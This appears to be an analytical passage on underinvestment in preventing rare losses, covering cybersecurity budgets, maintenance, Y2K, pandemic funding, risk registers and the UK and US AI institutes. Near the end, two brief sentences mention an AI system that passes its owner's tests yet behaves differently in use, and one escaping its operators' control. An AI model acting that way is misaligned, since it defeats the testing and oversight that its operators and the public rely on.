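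The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that harm to outsiders may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private companies. Executives interviewed by Gordon and colleagues gave such harm little or no weight when deciding what to spend on security. Computer networks make the problem worse because poor security at one company can expose others. As Gordon told Congress, a company that improves its security pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

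A company can have the weakest incentive to act early against very large losses, where waiting is most dangerous, because its owners bear only part of the harm. If a company worth $60 million causes $100 million of harm, its owners can usually lose no more than the $60 million, and the victims or the public bear the rest. Managers may still spend heavily to avoid ruin, since they would lose their jobs, but the owners have less reason to care whether the harm is $100 million or $1 billion.

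Better information would not fix this, but a law that made the company compensate its customers would. It would raise L from $2 million to $10 million, and spending $124,000 would then be in the company's own interest. A subsidy could also work, although Gordon acknowledged that the government did not know how large it should be. In a survey by Gordon and colleagues, executives said that cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do the most to make them spend more. They had a reason to favor these measures, since their companies would receive the money.

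If an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects a valid claim, the insurer keeps the money unless the customer complains or sues, and not every customer would be able to recover the loss. The insurer might then spend little on testing because customers bear the loss, even if its managers know exactly how often the system makes mistakes.

### Why prevention gets little credit

Prevention is also at a disadvantage inside the company because its benefit is losses that never happen, while a new product brings in revenue that everyone can see. Gordon points out that the better a company's security is, the fewer losses it will observe. He also argues that executives prefer raising revenue to cutting costs because the stock market rewards growth. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a successful product can lead to further sales. But if two projects add the same amount to profit at the same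 risk, and neither affects later years, the owners have no reason to favour the one that raises revenue.

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen case studies across industries such as chemicals, semiconductors and telecommunications, they found that urgent work repeatedly displaced maintenance, training and other improvements.

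Skipping maintenance raises output at first because the machines don't have to stop for it. Later, more of them break down. Staff then spend more time on repairs and have even less time for maintenance, which causes more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

The delay between cutting improvement work and the fall in performance makes it hard for managers to learn from their mistake. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers press workers to produce more, and each worker spends six more hours a week on production. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less wasted time, and four from cutting training and improvement work. The managers see only the extra output and conclude that the workers had been slacking, so they overestimate the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When performance falls months later, they apply more pressure.

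Promotions can strengthen the habit. Companies reward people who rescue failing projects, and those people become senior managers who favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen to his position this way. An employee who prevented a crisis would have had nothing comparable to show.

The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran for 10% to 15% less of the time. A team developed a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw that planned maintenance raised costs before it lowered them. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7%. The plants that took part may have had more willing managers,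 so the game may not explain the whole difference.

A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, made an even clearer mistake by burning off butane. After the refinery adopted the same approach, a team fixed the problem in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. The loss was certain and the refinery itself was paying for it, so neither rational discounting nor harm to outsiders explains the delay. Repenning and Sterman blame the belief that there was no time or money for improvement. This is one case from a successful programme, so it doesn't show how often companies leave such cheap remedies unused.

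These cases come close to testing whether inattention leads companies to cut prevention, because the companies made cuts when other problems became urgent, even though prevention had not become less valuable. But the urgent problems also took up staff time, so inattention was not the only cause. Incentives also mattered, because workers had to meet production targets.

Du Pont and BP could see whether maintenance was working because pumps break down often enough for a plant to count the failures. At Lima, pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A company facing a rare disaster has no comparable count, so the insurer cannot use one to judge whether checking its AI system is worthwhile.

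### Which low budgets are mistakes

Companies can spend nothing on a risk for very different reasons. The table uses the same formula as before, with α at 0.00001 and total harm of $10 million.

| Situation | Managers' estimate | True probability | Harm borne by the company | Best spending for the company | Best spending counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers underestimate the risk | 1% | 5% | $10 million | $124,000 | $124,000 |
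| Most of the harm falls on others | 5% | 5% | $2 million | $0 | $124,000 |
| The risk is too small to justify the remedy | 1% | 1% | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

A company that underestimates a risk is making a mistake, and better evidence should lead it to spend more on prevention. Skipping maintenance to meet this month's target is also a mistake if it costs the company more later, although the manager who does it may get promoted. It is also a mistake to wait for a breach to learn the odds of a rare or ruinous loss.

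If others bear most of the harm, a company that spends little on prevention is not making a mistake from its owners' point of view. It is unlikely to spend more unless it has to bear more of the loss.

A company is not underspending if it spends nothing on a small risk that is expensive to fix, or if it waits briefly when losses would be modest and it will soon know more. Some of these companies will still suffer a breach and look negligent afterwards.

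An outsider can't tell these companies apart by their budgets alone, but could ask the managers how likely they think the loss is, what evidence they have, and who would pay for the loss.

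## How cybersecurity gained a budget

Cybersecurity became a standing budget line even though few corporate security managers could say how likely a serious attack was. For *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security* (2006), Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues interviewed 36 American organizations, and none gave an example of estimating the probability of an attack. Yet these organizations spent an average of 5.7% of their computing budgets on security, and more than a third based the amount mainly on the previous year's.

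### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers without help from their users. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, wrote in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. The worm did no permanent damage, but with a few changes it could have done a lot.

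Each site looked after its own computers and nobody was responsible for the network's security, so sites had trouble getting warnings and repairs to one another during the outbreak. DARPA, the defence research agency that had built the original network, addressed part of this problem. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) describes how, twelve days after the attack, a DARPA official ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to start a response team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December.

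Within five weeks, the risk had a sponsor and a team working on it. The team could warn sites and coordinate repairs, but it had no authority to make anyone install them. GAO describes later break-ins through known flaws, including one where the software's supplier had not provided a repair and another where the site had not installed the repair.

There is little evidence that the worm changed what companies spent. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who analysed the worm, says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that his advisers had told him applied security research had no future, and that the attack suddenly made many people see a need for it. But in *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a blog post for his research centre, CERIAS, he recalls that until the late 1990s many people still thought security was just a matter of good habits. It took later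 attacks to persuade them otherwise. These are one expert's memories, mostly of universities. Companies may also have had good reason to do little in 1988, because the internet mainly served researchers and an internet worm could not reach a company that was not connected.

### Citibank and Microsoft

In 1994 a group of criminals including Vladimir Levin, a programmer in St Petersburg, broke into the system that Citibank's corporate customers used to move money. They transferred about $10 million, and the bank recovered all but about $400,000. In 1995 Citibank hired Steve Katz, generally regarded in the industry as the first chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting a company's computers and data.

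The change in staff and authority is clear, but the evidence about money is anecdotal. Accounts of how freely the bank let Katz spend come largely from later recollections, including his own, and don't compare its security budget before and after. A loss of $400,000 was trivial for a bank of that size, and Citibank probably cared much more about whether corporate customers would still trust it to move their money.

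Better figures are available for Microsoft. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in its web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to that software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all staff in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. The company put the cost at about $100 million. From 2004 most of its products also had to pass a security review before release, which gave security staff some power to delay a launch.

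Attention and financial pressure together help explain why Microsoft acted when it did. Security experts had criticized its software for years, and most of the damage from the worms fell on its customers. The flaws became expensive for Microsoft too once those customers had a reason to leave.

### Breach notification and card standards

Until 2003, an American company that lost its customers' data could usually keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect that July required companies to tell the state's residents if an unauthorized person had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses, notified about 35,000 Californians. After protests from officials elsewhere, it also notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Every other state eventually passed its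 own notification law.

California's law made breaches more expensive without giving security staff money or new powers. A company now had to pay for notices and might face lawsuits and lose customers. In the Gordon–Loeb model, these costs increase the loss L, which raises the amount worth spending on prevention. The law's exemption for encrypted data also gave companies a reason to buy encryption. It is hard to establish how much more they spent, because few companies publish their security budgets.

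Payment-card companies had a more direct influence on spending. In December 2004, Visa, MasterCard and others combined their separate security rules into one standard, PCI DSS, which shops and payment processors must meet to handle cards. It lists specific measures, such as firewalls and the encryption of card numbers sent over public networks. The largest merchants also need a formal assessment every year. A merchant that fails to meet the standard can be fined and can eventually lose the right to accept cards.

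A shop's security manager could therefore ask for money without estimating the chance of an attack. She only had to show that the shop would fail its assessment without the new equipment. In Gallaher and colleagues' 2005 interviews, organizations named Visa more often than any other client as requiring particular security measures.

### Target and the 2023 disclosure rule

In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) puts the total cost to the company at $292 million. Target's chief information officer resigned in March 2014 and its chief executive in May. Heavy losses from Target's expansion into Canada may also have contributed to the chief executive's departure. In June, Target hired its first chief information security officer. It also sped up its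 planned investment in more secure cards.

Breaches like this one also seem to have led other companies to raise their security budgets. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers at large organizations. Outside government, 88% said their security budget had grown, and none said it had shrunk. Most of those whose senior managers supported them attributed that support to recent breaches in the news, particularly one at the health insurer Anthem. One executive whose budget had nearly doubled said, "It's a unique time in the field because of the hype."

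News of this kind served as a reminder, but it also gave new information. Target's breach showed that an attack could cost a retailer hundreds of millions of dollars and that its top managers could lose their jobs.

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Each year they must also describe how they manage cybersecurity risks, how their boards oversee those risks and which managers are responsible. The rule doesn't require a company to spend a particular amount or appoint a security chief, but it makes having nobody in charge awkward, because the company would have to say so in its annual report. Claims that the rule has raised security budgets rest mostly on anecdotes and surveys, and budgets were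 already growing before it took effect.

### How security managers explain their budgets

Gallaher and colleagues asked organizations how much of their motivation for investing in security came from each of several sources. The average answers were:

| Source of motivation | Average share |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 30.1% |
| Computing staff's knowledge and the network's history | 18.9% |
| Clients' demands | 16.2% |
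| Internal or external audits | 12.4% |
| Current events, such as media coverage | 8.2% |
| A security failure inside the organization | 7.3% |
| Outside management of security | 5.0% |
| Other | 1.7% |

Regulation, clients and audits together account for 59%, while current events and internal failures account for less than 16%. These shares are managers' impressions of their own motives, not a breakdown of spending. They probably understate the effect of incidents, because incidents can also lead to regulation. California passed its notification law a few months after someone broke into a database of state employees' payroll records.

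Ten years later, the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed most often named perceived risk reduction and compliance with rules as the main drivers of their spending. When asked how they decided which threats to deal with first, they most often chose industry best practice and formal frameworks (structured lists of risks and controls), with past attacks on their own firm third.

Few executives chose "what peers are doing" as a way to set priorities, but peer feedback was the information they most often called valuable when choosing between tools. Most US executives belonged to groups where security chiefs share information. Only 7% thought their peers spent about the right amount, compared with 46% who thought their own organization did.

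These interviews may overstate corporate support for security. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants. A company with a well-regarded security chief is probably more likely to be on IBM's contact list than one that has never hired a security chief. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

Calculation had little influence in either study. Most of the organizations in the 2005 interviews said they calculated the return on security spending, but few could give details. One university had automated its password resets, which halved the number of calls to staff, so it could compare the cost of the system with the labour it saved. The calculation is sound, but it measures saved labour and leaves out the harm from an attack.

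Some of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed had stopped trying to calculate a return on security investment, which one from health care called "a fallacy". Another avoided telling his board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach over five years, because he didn't think this would persuade executives. Others found estimates useful for particular decisions. A security chief in finance calculated that finding software flaws early had saved his organization $1 million to $2 million, and hoped to find similar arguments for other projects.

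Poor data partly explain why such estimates are rare. RAND's *Cybersecurity Economic Issues* describes surveys that asked about "virus encounters", "data intrusions" and "security incidents" without common definitions, so their results are hard to combine. The managers still got security funded by citing a regulation, a client's contract or a recognized framework when they could not justify the spending with a probability.

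### How often a breach leads to more spending

The companies in these cases had suffered unusually prominent attacks. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used 722 responses to UK government surveys from 2018 to 2020, in which organizations described their most disruptive breach of the past year. Only 4.2% said they had increased security spending in response. Most of these breaches were cheap, and the average response on the survey's cost scale was close to the £1,000 to £5,000 band.

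Companies were more likely to increase cybersecurity spending after an expensive breach. Each step up the 12-step cost scale raised the odds of an increase by about 27%. The effect appeared stronger when an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, had discovered the breach. Shaikh and Siponen suggest that a firm that fails to find its own breach learns that its defences are weak. Embarrassment might also lead such a firm to spend more.

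The evidence on outsiders is fragile, however, because only about 30 organizations in the sample reported an increase, and the result would not reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The survey may also miss some spending, since a company that trained staff or changed software after a breach might not have described this as a larger security budget.

A small response to a small breach may be sensible. Five of the executives in the study by Moore and colleagues said they lacked adequate support from senior managers. Their firms had not had recent security problems and saw no need to do more than regulations required. The senior managers might have been relying too heavily on a few years without incidents, or they might have been right that their firms were unattractive targets.

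### What auditors can check

Compliance requirements helped security managers get money they might not otherwise have received. Several executives told Moore and colleagues that citing one was the most reliable way to get a project funded. This was especially important where senior managers gave little support. Of four executives who said they lacked that support, three relied mainly on compliance arguments to get a bigger budget.

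But auditors can only check some kinds of security. They can easily confirm that a company has a firewall, a password policy and training attendance records, but it is much harder to confirm that its staff would notice an intruder on a Sunday night and know what to do.

Suppose a retailer can afford only one of two projects, each costing $300,000 a year. Encrypting old records would prevent $200,000 a year in expected breach losses, and without it the retailer would fail its audit and face $250,000 in expected penalties. Monitoring suppliers' connections for intruders would prevent $400,000 in expected losses, but no auditor asks about it. The retailer is right to choose encryption, because it saves $450,000 rather than $400,000, even though monitoring would prevent twice as much harm from breaches. This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which paying workers for a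 measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones, except that here an outside body measures the task and the whole company responds.

Target's case shows how little passing an audit guarantees. Its chief executive said the company was certified as meeting the card standard in September 2013, about two months before the theft began. The thieves got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. Target had paid for a tool that worked, but it also needed people who would respond to the alarms, and auditors find that harder to test.

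The frameworks that executives praised can turn into checklists too. Moore and colleagues heard from at least one security chief whose main goal was to score well against a framework and keep audit findings low. Another said his organization often skipped the ten highest risks in its own framework and worked on the eleventh, because his team believed that one was the most important. He wondered why they put so much effort into a ranking they didn't follow. Either the ranking was misleading or the team was neglecting ten larger risks.

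Whom a security chief reports to may affect how he uses such a list. In the financial firms that described their reporting lines to Moore and colleagues, security chiefs reported to executives such as the chief risk officer or the chief operating officer. None reported to the chief information officer, who runs a company's computing. One of these security chiefs argued that security exists only to manage risk and should not be part of the computing department. In retail and government, most security chiefs still reported to the chief information officer, who may also have to deliver new systems on time and within budget.

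### Voluntary and mandated spending in hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, tested whether it matters why an organization spends on security. They compared proactive investments, made before a security failure, with reactive ones, made after. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013), a summary for a general audience, reports a sample of 2,386 US hospitals over five years.

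Proactive investments were associated with fewer failures. In a version of the analysis that valued tools such as firewalls and antivirus software at typical market prices, each extra unit of proactive spending went with a failure rate about 4% lower. Reactive spending had no clear association with the failure rate, but it may still have helped. A hospital that has just had a breach may have weaker systems than others or attract more attackers, so it might have done even worse without the new tools.

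Proactive spending was less strongly associated with fewer failures at hospitals under a legal mandate, where each extra unit went with a failure rate only about 1% lower. One explanation is that these hospitals bought what the law required instead of what they most needed. However, the mandates themselves were associated with fewer failures. For hospitals with no proactive spending, the model implies a failure rate 79% lower with a mandate than without one. Another explanation is therefore that mandates made hospitals deal with their most obvious weaknesses, leaving less for extra spending to achieve.

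A regulator should give organizations more freedom to choose if mandates push money towards the wrong things, but should keep the mandates if they mainly help the weakest organizations, and accept that the best-run hospitals gain little. The results do not settle which explanation is right, because the monetary version estimated costs from average prices and hospital size, not from hospitals' own accounts. Well-managed hospitals may also invest early and have fewer failures for other reasons, although Kwon and Johnson adjusted for self-selection.

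How thoroughly an organization adopts a security measure also seems to matter. In another study of health care, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found that organizations had fewer breaches when they integrated security more deeply into their computing processes and routines, though the benefit took time to appear. An annual audit could easily give the same result for a hospital that bought a tool last month and one that has built its daily work around it.

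### Do experienced managers invest earlier?

If companies invest too late because their managers have not learned that defences take time to build, experienced managers should invest earlier. Jalali tested this with a computer game and later published the work with Michael Siegel and Stuart Madnick (2019). The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in computing or security, and 29 master's students with no such experience.

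Each player ran a company for five simulated years and tried to maximize profit. Once a year, players decided how much of the computing budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, with up to 5% for each. Spending reduced profits at first, and defences took time to build up. Five attacks hit the company in every run. In the first level, the timing and force of the attacks were the same every run, so players could learn the pattern by repeating the game. In the second level, both were random.

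The professionals did not do significantly better than the students in either level. Jalali concluded that experience had not taught them to allow for the delay between paying for a defence and benefiting from it. He also reported that the professionals learned from repeated play, because those who played more rounds had significantly higher best scores. But the correlations between rounds played and best score were slightly larger for students (0.39 and 0.34, compared with 0.35 and 0.32), and significance was harder to reach with fewer students. Playing more rounds would also tend to raise the best score of a player who chose at random.

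The game is better evidence about how people handle delays than about whether companies spend too little. Every simulated company suffered five attacks in five years, so investing early was the right strategy by design. A real manager doesn't know whether a serious attack will come while she has the job. A professional who didn't invest early in the game may have been following a habit that had worked well in her job.

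### The case that low spending was reasonable

Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) gives the best reason to doubt that companies were neglecting security. Using a database of more than 12,000 incidents, Romanosky found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, about as much as such a company spent on computer security in a year and only 0.4% of its annual revenue. By comparison, retailers lose more than 1% of their revenue to theft and error. Even Target's famous $292 million loss came to about 0.4% of one year's revenue.

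Given these figures, a modest budget can be rational. Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue has a 10% chance each year of a breach costing $200,000. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year, so hiring a security specialist for $120,000 a year would not be worthwhile, even if the specialist prevented every breach. The British survey supports the same conclusion, since a company whose worst breach of the year cost a few thousand pounds had little reason to increase its budget.

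Romanosky's figures leave out the harm to customers whose data thieves stole. Notification laws and card standards shift some of that harm back onto the company. They may also explain part of the cost that Romanosky measured, because companies now pay to notify customers after a breach.

A typical cost also hardly reflects rare disasters. In Romanosky's data, a few extremely expensive incidents made the average cost far higher than the typical one. If the company with $50 million in revenue also had a 0.5% chance each year of a $30 million breach, its expected annual loss would rise from $20,000 to $170,000. The specialist would then be worth hiring if she could prevent more than about 70% of that loss. But as with other rare losses, the company's own records would be little help in estimating the 0.5% chance.

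## How governments fund prevention

Governments have less excuse than companies for neglecting rare disasters. A company can let its customers bear much of the harm, but a government answers to most of the people who would suffer. A government can also draw on records from the whole country instead of one firm, and it can borrow to build flood defences that may not be needed for decades. But legislators have limited time too, and voters judge them every few years.

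### Stable budgets and sudden jumps

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain public spending by how lawmakers divide their attention. Most programmes get roughly what they got last year, even as the needs they serve change, because few people with power examine them closely. When a crisis or a new government makes one issue urgent, lawmakers concentrate on it and may change its budget sharply.

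If the need for a programme grows by 6% a year for ten years and its budget by only 2%, the budget would then have to rise by 47% to catch up. Much of that increase would be overdue, though it would look like panic to someone who saw only that year's budget.

The delay is partly due to lawmakers' limited attention and partly because many of them have to agree before anything changes. Social Security had President Truman's attention, and he urged reforms for years before he signed them in August 1950, raising benefits by 77%.

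If lawmakers adjusted each budget in proportion to many small, independent pieces of information, the changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. As the theory predicts, real budgets have more tiny changes than that, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones. The table shows how 5,000 budget changes would be distributed under a bell curve and under a double exponential, a simple distribution with this shape, when both have the same average and standard deviation.

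| Size of change, in standard deviations from the average | Expected number, normal | Expected number, double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 990 | 1,490 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1,360 | 920 |
| More than 4 | 0.3 | 17 |

Very large changes seem to be even more common in real budgets than in the last column. *A general empirical law of public budgets*, a study by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, found that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power function, so each doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. The pattern held in parliamentary and presidential systems and at different levels of government.

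The exact formula is somewhat uncertain. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarizes a 2020 paper in which Matthias Fatke, Christian Breunig and Jones himself caution researchers against reading power laws into budget data too readily. The theory does not require a power law, only an excess of very small and very large changes.

A bigger difficulty is that factors other than attention could also produce this excess. Suppose annual budget changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2% for half of all programmes and 14% for the other half. Among 5,000 changes, about 11 would exceed four times the pooled standard deviation, even though no programme had behaved unusually. The distribution of changes is therefore consistent with Jones and Baumgartner's account, but researchers would need to examine the history of particular budgets to show that attention caused a jump.

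### Do voters reward preparedness?

Elected officials may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines data on US natural disasters, federal spending and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Doubling disaster relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average. Spending on preparedness brought no such gain, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of it prevents about $15 of future damage.

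If that estimate is even roughly right, the United States has spent its disaster money badly. Preparedness received just 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

The $15 figure is uncertain because it is inferred from damage that did not happen and depends on how long the benefits of past spending last. It also describes a period when the government spent little on preparedness and could presumably fund the best projects first, so a much larger programme might return less per dollar. Even if the return were a third of the estimate, preparedness would still be an excellent investment.

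The result about votes rests on only five presidential elections, and governments do not hand out relief at random. The result may also have less to do with voters' short memories than with how widely the benefits are shared. Relief often reaches a household as a payment, while preparedness may mean a stronger bridge that everyone uses. Voters might be rewarding money they received, and might not reward any public project whose benefits they share with thousands of others.

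In survey research published in *Political Behavior* and described by Route Fifty, people who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to support spending on preparedness than those with little exposure. The researchers blamed a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness over relief. The finding is hard to reconcile with the flood insurance data, in which a flood did lead households to buy cover. Perhaps people who live through a flood learn to protect themselves but, because aid follows, come to see sending aid as the government's job.

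Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that the public values preparedness more than legislators think. But people can support preparedness in a survey without giving anything up, whereas Healy and Malhotra measured votes. Both findings can be true if people like preparedness when a researcher mentions it but forget about it when they vote. If so, a legislator who wanted credit for preparedness would have to keep reminding voters of it.

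### Pandemic funding

Public health officials often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. The US federal budget shows this cycle fairly clearly. Congress pays for a modest standing programme every year and adds emergency money when an outbreak frightens people.

The main standing programme in the United States gives state and local health departments money to prepare for emergencies. Its funding grew quickly after the 2001 anthrax attacks and reached about $940 million in 2003. By 2019, the year before COVID-19 reached the country, it had shrunk to $675 million. Funding for a companion programme for hospitals fell from about $515 million to about $265 million over the same period.

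The emergency money looks quite different:

| Occasion | President's request | What Congress approved |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $3.8 billion that December and more in 2006 |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Preparing for the next pandemic, 2022 | $81.7 billion over five years | Nothing |

The response to Zika shows how a new problem can draw money away from prevention. While Congress took more than seven months to approve any funding, the White House moved $589 million from other purposes in April 2016, including $510 million from funds for Ebola. The danger of another Ebola outbreak had not changed. But this does not show that officials had forgotten about Ebola, because the Zika outbreak needed money as well as attention. Mosquito season was approaching, and the Ebola funds were available.

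Bird flu was an exception because the funding request came before the virus had infected anyone in the United States. President Bush had read John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza pandemic that summer and pressed his staff for a plan. Hurricane Katrina had also just shown what happens when a government is unprepared. A novel risk can get money if a powerful person takes an interest in it, but governments can rarely count on that when they set budgets.

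Funding for the standing programmes rose only modestly after COVID-19. Congress spent more than $4 trillion on the pandemic and its economic effects, yet by 2023 the programme for health departments had risen only to $735 million, less than half of its 2003 level after inflation. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding, but by the end of 2023 a new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank had raised about $2 billion in total.

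Fading attention explains some of the decline, but part of it was deliberate. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending both standing programmes, and its health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. Officials said they doubted that such vaccines worked well enough against respiratory viruses. These officials remembered the pandemic but had drawn different conclusions from it, and reminding them of it would not have changed their budget.

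### The year 2000 problem

A risk can get funding even when it is new, as the year 2000 problem did. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900. No organization had been through a change of century with computers, so there was no record of past losses. American companies and governments still spent around $100 billion on the problem, by the Commerce Department's estimate, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government.

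The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971, but most organizations did little about the Year 2000 problem until the second half of the 1990s. A manager in 1985 could reasonably assume that the company would replace its software before 2000. As the date approached, however, several features of the risk made it easy to fund.

Everyone knew when the Year 2000 computer failures would happen, so no manager could expect them to fall in a successor's term. Staff could also test for them by setting a computer's clock forward. The tests produced a list of faulty programs, and programmers could estimate the cost of each repair. Officials were also held accountable for the work. President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate it, agencies reported every quarter on how many of their most important systems were ready, and a congressman, Stephen Horn, gave each agency a letter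 grade. In late 1998 Congress added more than $3 billion in emergency funds. The share of those systems that were ready rose from about a fifth in 1997 to nearly all by December 1999.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was necessary. The economist John Quiggin thought most of it was wasted. Countries such as Italy and South Korea started late and spent much less, yet they also had few serious failures. On this view, organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

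Defenders of the effort reply that the late starters relied less on computers and used repairs that software suppliers had already developed for customers elsewhere. They also point to the faults that testers found and fixed, and to the failures that still occurred. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

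Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose checking and repairing a payroll program in advance costs $100,000, and without repairs it has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $150,000. The expected cost of waiting is only $30,000. If the same odds apply to a hospital system whose failure would do $2 million of harm, the expected cost of waiting is $400,000. Organizations that applied one standard to every system probably overspent on their payroll programs, but hospitals would still have been reckless to wait.

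The year 2000 problem was funded even though it was novel, which counts against the simple claim that familiar risks displace novel ones. But it was also measurable, and it had an end date, so nobody had to defend its budget for a second decade. AI misalignment has no such date, and its remedies are much harder to check, because an AI system can pass every test its owner thought to run and still behave differently in use.

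### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's version of a company's risk register. The UK has published one since 2008, based on a longer classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning a severe but plausible version of the event, and grade its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

In the 2023 edition, the lowest likelihood grade covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance over the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. The top impact grade for deaths starts just above 1,000, while the register's pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths. Grades this wide can misrank risks, as they did in the insurer's risk matrix. An event with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. An event with a 10% chance of killing 1,500 would score 4 for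 likelihood and 5 for impact, although its expected death toll is less than a sixth as large.

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government gave too little weight to unlikely but severe events, and that the two-year period it then used for its risk assessments was too short. Since nobody can estimate the probability of such events well, the committee wanted officials to pay more attention to how vulnerable the country was and how well it could recover. It also recommended a government chief risk officer. The government later lengthened the assessment period for most risks to five years.

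A high risk score does not guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza ranked at or near the top of the UK's risk assessments for years before 2020. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed a virus like influenza and gave little thought to stopping the spread. The risk register also comes with no funding, so the lead department for each risk has to find the money.

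AI fits this system poorly. The 2023 register called it a chronic risk, one that builds up over time and makes other dangers worse, and gave it no score. The 2025 edition also has no scored entry for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and in July 2025 the government moved chronic risks, including AI, to a separate analysis. A fair argument for this is that AI could affect many entries, from cyberattacks to disease outbreaks, so a single score would mean little. But a department asking for money to prevent an AI failure can't point to a score, or to a worst-case scenario that other departments have accepted.

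### The UK and US AI institutes

The UK funded work on AI risks without waiting for a score, setting up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States announced an institute of the same name that month. In 2025, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own, which is part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

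The British institute and CAISI do overlapping work. The British institute studies what advanced AI can do, tests powerful models before release, and develops ways to reduce the risks. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), CAISI plans to test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, analyse advanced Chinese models, and assess the state of AI progress. Gates and Szakal also expect CAISI to speed up innovation and help American AI win customers abroad, so it has to promote the industry whose products it tests.

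The budgets are far apart:

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | £60 million (about $80 million) | $10 million to $11 million |
| Next steps | An extra £120 million, over an unstated period | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Length of commitment | Plans to 2029/30 | One year at a time |

The British figures look like a small example of what Jones and Baumgartner describe. The research plans of DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, allocated the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and exactly £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million. If the institute spreads this over the three years from 2027/28, its annual budget will rise to £100 million.

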